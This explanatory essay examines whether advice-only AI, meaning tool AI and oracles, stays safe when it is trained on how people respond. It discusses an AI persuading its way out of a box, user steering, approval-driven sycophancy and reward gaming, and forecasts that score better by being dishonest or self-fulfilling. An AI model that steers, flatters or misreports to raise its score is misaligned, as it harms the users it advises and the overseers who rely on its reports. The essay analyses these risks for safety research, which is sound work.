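# Why an AI That Only Gives Advice May Not Stay an Adviser Once It Sees How People Respond

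## Why does an AI that only gives advice seem safe?

An AI adviser is a system that affects the world only through what people do after reading its output. Examples include a route planner that displays directions and a medical chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from causing harm, have long discussed limiting very capable AI to this role because people can always decline to follow its advice. But an adviser in regular use gives advice thousands or millions of times, and its developers often use records of what people did next to improve it. People can ignore any one piece of advice, but that alone doesn't determine what effects the system can have over many rounds of advice and improvement.

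The route planner shows why the idea appeals. A driver enters a destination, the planner displays a route and an estimated time, and the driver takes the route or goes another way. The planner has no hold on the steering wheel. From cases like this people draw an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The system acts on the world only through the words and pictures it shows to people.
2. People are free to ignore those words and pictures.
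3. So the advice changes nothing unless a person chooses to act on it.
4. So power over what happens stays with people, and the system is safe.

"Safe" here means that a person decides whether to act on the advice, not that the advice is good. The planner may well send the driver into a traffic jam, but the driver can check the route against a map, ask someone else or stop using the planner altogether. A fault in a self-driving car can end in a collision before anyone can object.

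### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

The best-known version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

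Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that begin with the same calculation, which finds the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also give high values of P. His example was Google Maps, which, as he understood it, considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky wrote that the software has no overall quantity to maximise, and so has "no reason to try to 'trick' me".

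This argument is stronger than the four steps above because it does not rely only on the user's freedom to refuse. It adds that the tool is not pursuing a goal when it displays its results. On this account, a tool can still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect a slanted summary, since neither the calculation nor the summary is an instruction to change anything in the world. Karnofsky also thought the design was practical, because in nearly all existing software programmers can separate the step that scores options from the step that executes one, and leave out the second. He answered the objection that a tool might do dangerous things to gather data by saying that a tool takes D as fixed. If more data would help, it can display that fact and leave the collecting to people.

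Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He sketched the whole program in two lines, which compute a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action and then print it. Tallinn objected that someone could turn the tool into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and carries out whatever comes back. He also doubted that anyone could easily define a class of AI systems without goals, because even a system that only answers questions might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true.

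Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, replied to Karnofsky within days. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) criticised the seemingly harmless second instruction, "summarise this calculation in a user-friendly manner". The best plan for a large problem will be a long list of technical steps that no reader can assess directly, so people will judge the summary instead. The system therefore needs a criterion for a good summary. If that criterion is how people react, the top-ranked output may be a terrible plan with an attractive description. Armstrong added that most plans go better when a very capable AI helps oversee them, so plans that keep bringing people back for more advice will tend to rank higher.

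Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, and some of the scenarios in the post (plans to kill or lobotomise everyone under a cheerful label) depend on that assumption. But the point about the criterion applies to any adviser whose developers grade its output by the response it gets, which could include a route planner.

### Oracles, and the reader as a way out

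In AI safety, an oracle is a possibly very capable AI that can only answer questions. The standard treatment is *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (*Minds and Machines*, 2012). Karnofsky was right to insist that his tool was something else. A tool is supposed to be harmless because it has no goals. Researchers who study oracles allow that the system may have goals, perhaps bad ones, and ask how far confinement, or "boxing", would help.

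Limiting an AI to giving advice would help somewhat. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper from the same Oxford group, gives two reasons. A system without machinery of its own cannot build a means of escape, which removes many dangers. A safe oracle is also easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians and communists would give very different values to a machine that acts on their behalf, but they would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

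The same researchers saw that the person who reads the answers can act on the world, so a system that can persuade the reader has a way out of the box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls this social engineering and cites an informal experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a central figure at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI against people acting as gatekeepers, each of whom stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. He argued his way out in three of five attempts. Five games with volunteers and a small stake are weak evidence, and they only tested a dramatic request made in a single sitting. The paper also mentions that, without any such request, people might gradually become dependent on the oracle, until it mattered so much to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

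Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested precautions against both dangers. Operators could restrict the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at persuasion, though the answers could still push people in one direction. They could also reset the oracle after every run so that it couldn't carry out a plan over several conversations. This second precaution makes sense only if part of the danger comes from repeated conversations. The researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "remains potentially dangerous". Later researchers proposed oracle designs meant to remove the incentive to influence the reader.

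Many AI systems now not only advise but also write and run software, send messages and operate websites. The advice-only case still matters, partly because serious people still propose it as the safe alternative to such systems. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would build theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers are still debating such designs. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 point that isolation guarantees little if the system's aims conflict with its users', and adds that advice can change the very outcome it is about.

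The other reason is how people use AI. They ask chatbots about their own lives, a practice that *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares with consulting ancient oracles. An oracle's ambiguous reply left the interpretation to the person who asked, while a chatbot is always available and gives specific, confident answers that leave much less to interpret. Even a system that acts directly becomes an adviser whenever it has to ask a person to approve its next step.

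### Score, policy and training on feedback

Engineers wrote the ranking rule in Karnofsky's Google Maps example. Developers now train most AI advisers instead, which changes what it means to say that a system has no goal.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its output from what it has observed. A chatbot's policy takes in the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Training pushes the system to increase a score, which researchers usually call a reward. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a search through possible policies for one that gets a high total score. The system produces outputs, each output is scored, and the training program adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. The score can come directly from a person or from a second program, such as one trained to predict how a person would rate each output.

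If one way of wording a recommendation earns higher grades than another, training will make that wording more common, whatever the reason for the higher grades. The system does not have to know that a score exists, or want anything, for this to happen.

The score differs from Karnofsky's parameter P. P ranks the options within one calculation, and the user can see or change it, for example by asking for the fastest route, the shortest route, or one without motorways. The score determines which policy the user gets before they start using the system, and nothing on the screen reveals it. An agent, in Karnofsky's sense, carries out the action it selects, while an adviser displays it and waits. This distinction concerns only the last step, not whether the score that shaped the system depended on what people did with its earlier output. An adviser with no means of acting for itself can still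 be the product of a search for outputs that get people to act.

Google Maps has moved some way from Karnofsky's picture. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* explains that the company collects data while people use turn-by-turn directions and uses it to improve the service. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-ranking system that Google researchers trained on about 110 million trips users had driven with navigation on. The method infers people's preferences from the roads they took. On later trips, the system's top-ranked driving route exactly matched the driver's actual route about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-tuned ranking rule.

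The gain most likely came from new routes that suit drivers better. The researchers graded the planner on agreement with trips that drivers had already made, using a fixed two-week sample, so it would be wrong to say it learned to steer people. But the drivers in that sample had Google's directions in front of them, so some of the apparent road preferences in the data are just drivers following the planner. Karnofsky's D was a fixed body of facts about roads and traffic, and here it includes people's responses to earlier advice.

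### The mistaken step

The error in the four-step argument lies between steps 3 and 4. Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, identifies it in a sentence: being free to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a whole relationship. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, also takes driving directions as an example. Someone starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later the person follows the route turn by turn and could no longer work it out alone. At every junction in that year the person was free to turn the other way. (Oberman goes on to build a formal model of this growing reliance.)

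An example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose a planner can recommend the ring road in either of two wordings. With the first, 50 in every 100 drivers take the ring road; with the second, 60 do. This share is the uptake, or how often people do what the advice recommends. Suppose also that the developers' score rises with uptake, perhaps because they assume that drivers like the routes they follow. Training will then favour the second wording. Over 10,000 trips, about 1,000 more cars will use the ring road than under the first wording. Step 2 was true on every trip, since every driver could refuse the advice, and 4,000 did. Step 3 was also true, since each car went where its driver chose to take it, but the choice of wording still decided where about 1,000 cars went.

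Step 4 is a claim about totals. It requires that, over the whole series, outcomes stay roughly where people would have put them without the system's influence. The freedom to refuse doesn't keep them there, because a refusal affects traffic only if someone makes it, and advice can change how often people refuse.

The best defense of the argument is that people are free over the long run too, since the driver can delete the planner on any day of the year. That is true, but to use that freedom the driver needs some sign that things have gone wrong, and each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. The extra thousand cars show up only when the two wordings are compared, which the developers can do but an individual driver cannot.

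The mistake is an informal fallacy, which means that the premises fail to support the conclusion, even though the conclusion may be true. For some advisers it surely is true. An old satellite navigation unit reads its maps from a disc and plans routes by a rule its engineers wrote. It never receives any record of whether drivers followed its directions, and nobody adjusts it according to what they did. It therefore has no feedback loop, the cycle in which advice changes behaviour and the observed behaviour changes later advice. Without that loop, the unit will not drift towards whatever wording or route gets the most compliance, even if the driver never thinks of ignoring the directions.

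## What changes when the adviser can see whether its advice was followed?

A medical trial shows every stage of the feedback loop that the old navigation unit lacks. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to choose text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. The stages were:

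1. Message: each day an algorithm picked a text for each patient. Some texts stressed the benefits of taking the medicine, some the consequences of skipping it, and some mentioned loved ones.
2. Human action: the patient took the medicine or didn't.
3. Outcome: the medicine, or its absence, affected the patient's health.
4. Observation: an electronic cap on the pill bottle recorded when the patient took a dose.
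5. Score: the algorithm counted doses taken as success.
6. Changed message: the algorithm updated its predictions of what worked for whom, and chose the next text accordingly.

Here the loop probably helped patients. Over six months, the 29 patients who received texts took their medicine 74.3% of the time, against 67.7% for the 31 who received none. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the gain was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Because the comparison group got no texts, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the learning and how much from a daily reminder. But the mix of messages did change, from frequent warnings about skipping the medicine to texts about its benefits.

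Outsiders rarely see all six stages. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed research on recommender systems in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) and found only a few studies that followed the loop. The data usually show what users chose but not which recommendations they had just seen, and researchers don't know how often platforms retrain their models. A few developers have since published details.

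### Conversation, memory and retraining

A person's response can get back to the adviser by three routes, which differ in what they change.

Within a conversation, the user's response becomes part of the chatbot's next input. If a patient writes that the side effects sound bad, the chatbot's next reply talks about side effects, though its policy hasn't changed. Habits can still carry over from one reply to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how engineers tried to stop a model from using too many emojis. They hid all emojis from the program that scored its replies, so emojis could no longer directly raise a reply's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

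Memory lets an adviser use a person's responses in later sessions. The algorithm in the diabetes trial used each patient's record of past texts and doses, so two patients with the same illness could get different texts on the same morning. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom propose resetting an oracle after every run, which would prevent it from remembering earlier responses.

A reset would not stop developers from retraining the system on its logs, and retraining changes the policy itself. One person's refusal then affects what other people see, including first-time users. This cycle can be fast. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a system that suggests programmers' next edits and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor, the company that makes it, needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next training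 step. Meta's characters went through 15 versions in about 15 months, and each time the engineers rebuilt part of the training data from recent conversations.

### What the score counts

The three routes only carry information back. How that information affects training depends on whether developers score the adviser on uptake, approval, accuracy or outcome.

Whether advice was followed is often the easiest thing to record. In a simplified version of Cursor's formula, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That looks like a real improvement, since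 much of the annoyance of such tools comes from useless interruptions, but the formula doesn't account for the quality of the accepted code.

Approval means people say or show that they liked the advice. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them from real users than the baseline, while its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one example the chatbot answered a greeting with a farewell.

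*CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar problem with thumbs-up reactions, which cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. It treats such signals as too easy to game for direct training and uses them only to help rank candidate replies. The concern is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear because training rewards approval.

An adviser scored on accuracy is rewarded when its statements turn out to be true. It can't raise its score by steering an event if its statement doesn't influence that event.

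Outcome scores measure what the advice led to, such as a change in blood sugar. The diabetes trial instead scored uptake, meaning the doses patients took. Because doctors had already prescribed the medicine, taking it was a fair stand-in for better health. An outcome score is usually closest to what people want from an adviser, but results arrive late, have many other causes, and often never reach the developer.

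### The same treatment in two wordings

An invented example shows how more patients can follow advice without their health improving overall. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 50 would gain 1 unit of health from a treatment and 50 would lose 1. The adviser can't tell who would benefit, but patients have some idea, perhaps because they know how they reacted to similar drugs. The adviser can describe the treatment plainly or alarm patients by dwelling on what might happen without it.

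| Wording | Patients who take the treatment | Of these, gain 1 | Of these, lose 1 | Uptake | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Alarming | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The alarming wording scores higher than the plain one on uptake but lower on net benefit, so the wording selected depends on which score is used. The alarming wording brings in 30 extra patients, of whom 5 gain from the treatment and 25 lose. Most patients who would lose from the treatment decline it when the wording is plain, but the alarming wording leads many of them to set aside what they know and accept it.

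The result depends on the figures. If most of the 30 extra patients had stood to gain, the alarming wording would have come out ahead on both scores. Uptake is a good guide when the advice suits nearly everyone, but misleading when the people who hesitate have good reasons to.

A program can find the alarming wording without understanding people. It can send each wording to 100 patients at random, count how many take the treatment, and from then on send everyone the wording with the higher count. This takes only two counters and a comparison, and nothing in the program represents fear or illness. Training by small adjustments leads to the same result. If the system uses the alarming wording with probability q, average uptake is 0.4 + 0.3q, so every increase in q raises the score until q reaches 1. Average net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2q, which is highest when q is 0. In a related example, Cursor's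 developers say they train their system to hit a target acceptance rate without building an explicit model of acceptance, though they presume that it forms some internal estimate during training.

Uptake is also easier to learn from than net benefit. With 100 patients per wording, the gap in uptake is about 4.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), while the gap in net benefit is twice its standard error. A developer would need about 500 patients per wording to see the gap in benefit as clearly, and would have to wait to see whether the treatment worked.

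### The causal condition for an incentive to steer

A system has an incentive to steer people when changing what they do would raise its score. Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to check for such incentives using causal influence diagrams. One node in each diagram stands for the system's decision, another for its score, and the rest for relevant things in the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it decides.

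*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an "instrumental control incentive", which a system has if it can influence its score by way of some variable X. The test is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. With the uptake score, the path runs from the message through the patient's choice to the score. With the outcome score, it also passes through the patient's health. Either score could therefore lead the system to steer the patient's choice, though in the example the two scores favor opposite directions.

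A path shows only that an incentive can exist. If both wordings had the same effect on patients, the path would still be there, but neither wording would score higher. An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used a looser test that required only a path from X to the score. By that test, a route planner scored on arrival times has an incentive concerning the rain, because dry roads would help, even though no route can stop the rain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the older definition for including things the system cannot bring about, and separated incentives to control something from incentives to respond to it.

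Seeing whether its advice was followed does not by itself give an adviser an incentive to influence people. Suppose a route planner detects a missed turning and calculates a new route, but its score depends only on whether the displayed route was the shortest from the car's current position. The driver's behaviour affects the next message, but getting the driver to obey does not raise the score. The reverse case, where the score depends on behaviour the system never observes, matters more in practice. A leaflet generator may never receive any information about its readers, but if its developers retrain it each month on how many readers booked an appointment, its leaflets affect its score through what readers do.

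Cutting the path removes the system's incentive to change people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. A standard example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a point for each click. It could earn more by changing the user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. One redesign instead scores the system on the clicks it would get if the user's opinions stayed the same. The system then gains nothing by changing those opinions, but as the Alignment Forum post *counterfactual control incentives* points out, the posts shown to the user can still affect them.

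### Incentives that the training method hides

A diagram shows whether steering would improve the adviser's performance, but not whether a particular training method will lead the adviser to learn this. The second question had received little attention by 2020, when Krueger, Maharaj and Leike offered what they described as the first published tests for it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. They called an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "hidden" if the learner would still not learn that behaviour, and "revealed" if it would. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it is too weak a learner to do so.

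In their simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the expected squared error in that round. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A high guess therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. A learner that guesses high fails the test, because the designers want it to predict the numbers without making them more predictable.

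Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error just made, and a high guess always makes that error worse. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same error formula but added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, learners often failed the test. The selection step compares learners by their error at the end of an interval, and by then a learner that had been guessing high faced an easier task, so it could outperform the others and be copied.

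A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should never cooperate. It again passed with ordinary training, and adding population-based training again made it fail often. A standard method called Q-learning failed even without such an outer layer, in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions that the researchers had set by hand. In those runs the learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the rewards of having cooperated before, which misled the learner about the value of cooperating.

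Those experiments used tiny learners in artificial games. The researchers also built a somewhat richer simulation of news recommendation, in which every article shown makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so weaker ones seem not to have detected the incentive. Because the researchers wrote the influence on users into the simulation, its results are evidence about learning algorithms, but we can infer very little from them about real readers.

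The proposed remedy was context swapping, in which several learners rotate through several copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its surroundings has usually moved on before the benefit arrives, so another learner gets the benefit instead. In the two small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, though up to 20% of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and very frequent selection. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the drift. The users in each copy had changed differently, so a recommender suited to one copy could be wrong for the next, and the researchers concluded that the method wasn't appropriate there.

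Commercial development can have a similar two-layer structure. Meta's engineers trained their characters one reply at a time, which looks short-sighted in the same sense as the training of the learners in the tests. They then compared versions by how much real users engaged with them over a week. A version that changed users' habits in ways that increased engagement later in the week could win the comparison even though no training step rewarded doing so. The similar structure isn't evidence that this happened, and with 15 versions there is far less to select from than with hundreds of simulated learners.

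*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) cites Krueger and colleagues and extends the question to language models trained on users' reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that can change the preferences people use to judge them. It likens the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings to short-sighted learning, because that training treats each reply as a single action with its own reward. Such training gives some protection against strategies whose reward comes only many replies later, but none in the treatment example, where the patient decides right after the message and the alarming wording earns its higher score immediately.

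## Can an adviser scored only on accuracy still steer people?

In the treatment example, the developer could stop scoring uptake and grade the adviser only on accuracy. That can still reward the adviser for steering people. People usually consult an adviser because they intend to act on the answer, and their actions can change the event that the answer was about. A forecast can then earn a better grade by making the event easier to predict. This doesn't happen with weather forecasts, because tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on today's forecast.

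### What squared error rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what then happened. One common rule, squared error, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between that number and the forecast. A forecast of 0.7 gets an error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the forecast is p and the event's real chance is q, the expected error is

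q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast p is from the real chance q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and runs from 0.25 for a fair coin down to 0 for a certainty. When the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can only reduce (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if this honest report always has a better expected score than any other. But when people react to the forecast, q depends on p, and the forecaster can also lower the expected error by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

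### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative when people's reactions to it change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general mathematical treatment of such predictions. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

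Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside a predictive model, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a data point Z. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model's performative risk is its average error in the world its own predictions have helped to shape. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data this one produces, so retraining on those data gives back the same model.

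Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. Suppose an event's real chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the real chance exactly 75%. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected squared error, is 83.3%. It makes the real chance only 76.7%, so it is off by almost 7 points, but its expected squared error is 0.1833. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the event more certain, which lowers the expected error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

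Retraining leads to the stable forecast instead. If the developers start with a forecast of 70%, the event happens 74% of the time, so the next model forecasts 74%. The event then happens 74.8% of the time, and after a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β is the fastest the slope of the error can change, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition. For a single probability graded by squared error, γ/β equals 1, so retraining settles if moving the forecast by one point moves the real chance by less than one point. In the coin example, the real chance moves by a fifth of a point.

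If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a planner gives a traffic jam there at least a 50% chance, so the jam forms only when the forecast is below 50%. A planner retrained on each result would alternate forever between forecasts of 0% and 100%. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers whether a recognised forecaster with influence over the stock market might defeat its own predictions in a similar way.

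When reactions are weak, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the error responds to changes in the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal, and they offer methods for reducing performative risk directly. Reducing performative risk can be the wrong target for an adviser whose readers want the truth, since in the coin example it leads to the exaggerated forecast.

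### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it. If the AI announces 10%, few people withdraw their money and the chance is 10%. If it announces 98%, depositors rush to the bank and the chance is 98%. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and honest in the sense that they match the real chance once people have read them. The expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the second. An AI that chooses the forecast with the lower error therefore makes a run almost certain, even though its score doesn't count withdrawals. Anyone who later checked its forecasts against events would find them very accurate.

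The example is adapted from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where the self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected error of 0.09, so an adviser scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer either. But under the paper's formula for depositors' reactions, announcing 100% would make the chance of a run 94.6%, with an expected error of 0.054. That is lower than the error of any honest forecast, so the best-scoring announcement is both false and ruinous for the bank.

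*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), an earlier forum post by three of the same researchers, Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, proves that this preference is general. If a strictly proper rule treats the two outcomes alike, then of two self-fulfilling forecasts, the one further from 50% always gets the better expected score. This doesn't always favor the worse outcome. If the self-fulfilling forecasts had been 2% and 90%, the same rule would have favored the 2% forecast, which kept the bank open. But the choice depends on how predictable each outcome is, not on the depositors' interests.

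The post explains the incentive by comparing it to betting. Being graded by a proper scoring rule is mathematically equivalent to trading bets that pay out if the predicted event happens. A trader who already holds many such bets gains if the event becomes more likely, so overpaying for one more can be worthwhile if the purchase itself raises the event's chances.

Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is a flat 0% or 100%. The forecast's influence limits how dishonest it can be. With two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the forecast and the real chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%.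 The coin example reaches this limit, with a gap of 6.7 points (a fifth of 33.3). In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of reaction, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the real probabilities was 0.10. Real readers don't react at random, so this average shows only that sizeable errors can occur outside specially built cases.

With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues could choose a scoring rule that brought the best-scoring report as close to honest as they liked. But every rule that does this makes accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. They imagine paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for precision near one-half. Even then, the expert would have a reason to prefer one self-fulfilling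 forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee reports arbitrarily close to honest.

### Advice between options

One way around the problem is to ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each possible response. A client choosing between two treatments would ask for the chance of success with each. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasts with the right conditions attached have a correct answer that the forecast can't change. It also shows that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't reward giving that answer. The client takes only one of the options, so only one of the forecasts can be checked against what happens.

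Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.05. The adviser knows both figures, and the client takes whichever option has the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Client takes | Client's real chance of success | Adviser's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | A | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | B | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The false report cuts the adviser's expected error by more than three-quarters and almost eliminates the client's chance of success. The forecast for B is true, and the forecast for A is never tested. If 1,000 clients took this advice, about 50 would succeed, as the adviser had said. Longer records would not expose the false report, because they would contain no results for A.

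Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. As Hudson (2024) recounts in *Joint Scoring Rules*, they proved that if a client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single adviser leads the client to the best one. The same incentive arises under rules other than squared error, and Hudson repeats their example with a logarithmic rule.

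Paying for accuracy can also reward an adviser for steering people towards the option that earlier forecasts got most wrong, rather than the most predictable one. In a decision market, several experts forecast the result of each option in turn, and the organiser pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert instead falsely claims that wind has no chance, while still reporting one-third for solar, the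 company invests in solar. The expert thinks solar is the worse investment but expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting its forecast.

Chen and colleagues had already found a way to restore honesty in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The decision maker must choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being taken, and must divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If an option with a 10% chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by ten. The larger score offsets the lower chance of being chosen, so the expert's expected score is the same as if the decision maker had tested every option.

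In the example with A and B, suppose the client takes the option with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other option one time in ten. With the division, honest reports have an expected error of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. The false report about A has an expected error of 0.6456 when tested, and adding 0.0475 for B brings the dishonest adviser's total to 0.6931, so honesty gives the better score. Without the division, the same random choice would give an expected error of about 0.19 for honest reports and 0.11 for dishonest ones, so dishonesty would score better.

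The drawback is that the client must sometimes take an option that looks bad. With honest advice, success falls from 70 in 100 to 63.5 in 100. The client could take the worse-looking option only once in a thousand times, but would then have to multiply its score by a thousand, so a single result could outweigh all the others. Chen and colleagues proved that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The threat to choose at random also works only if experts believe it, and Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone would follow through, since a manager who believes one job candidate is better will not hire the other because of a dice roll.

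Another solution, from their 2014 paper, is to ask one expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts and pay the expert according to the decision maker's preferences over the results. This doesn't require random choice, but someone has to write those preferences into the payment rule. That gives up the main attraction of scoring accuracy, which is that nobody has to specify what a good outcome is.

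### Grading two advisers against each other

Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and giving each one its ordinary accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one adviser steers the client towards a more predictable option, all the advisers find that option easier to predict, and the benefit cancels out.

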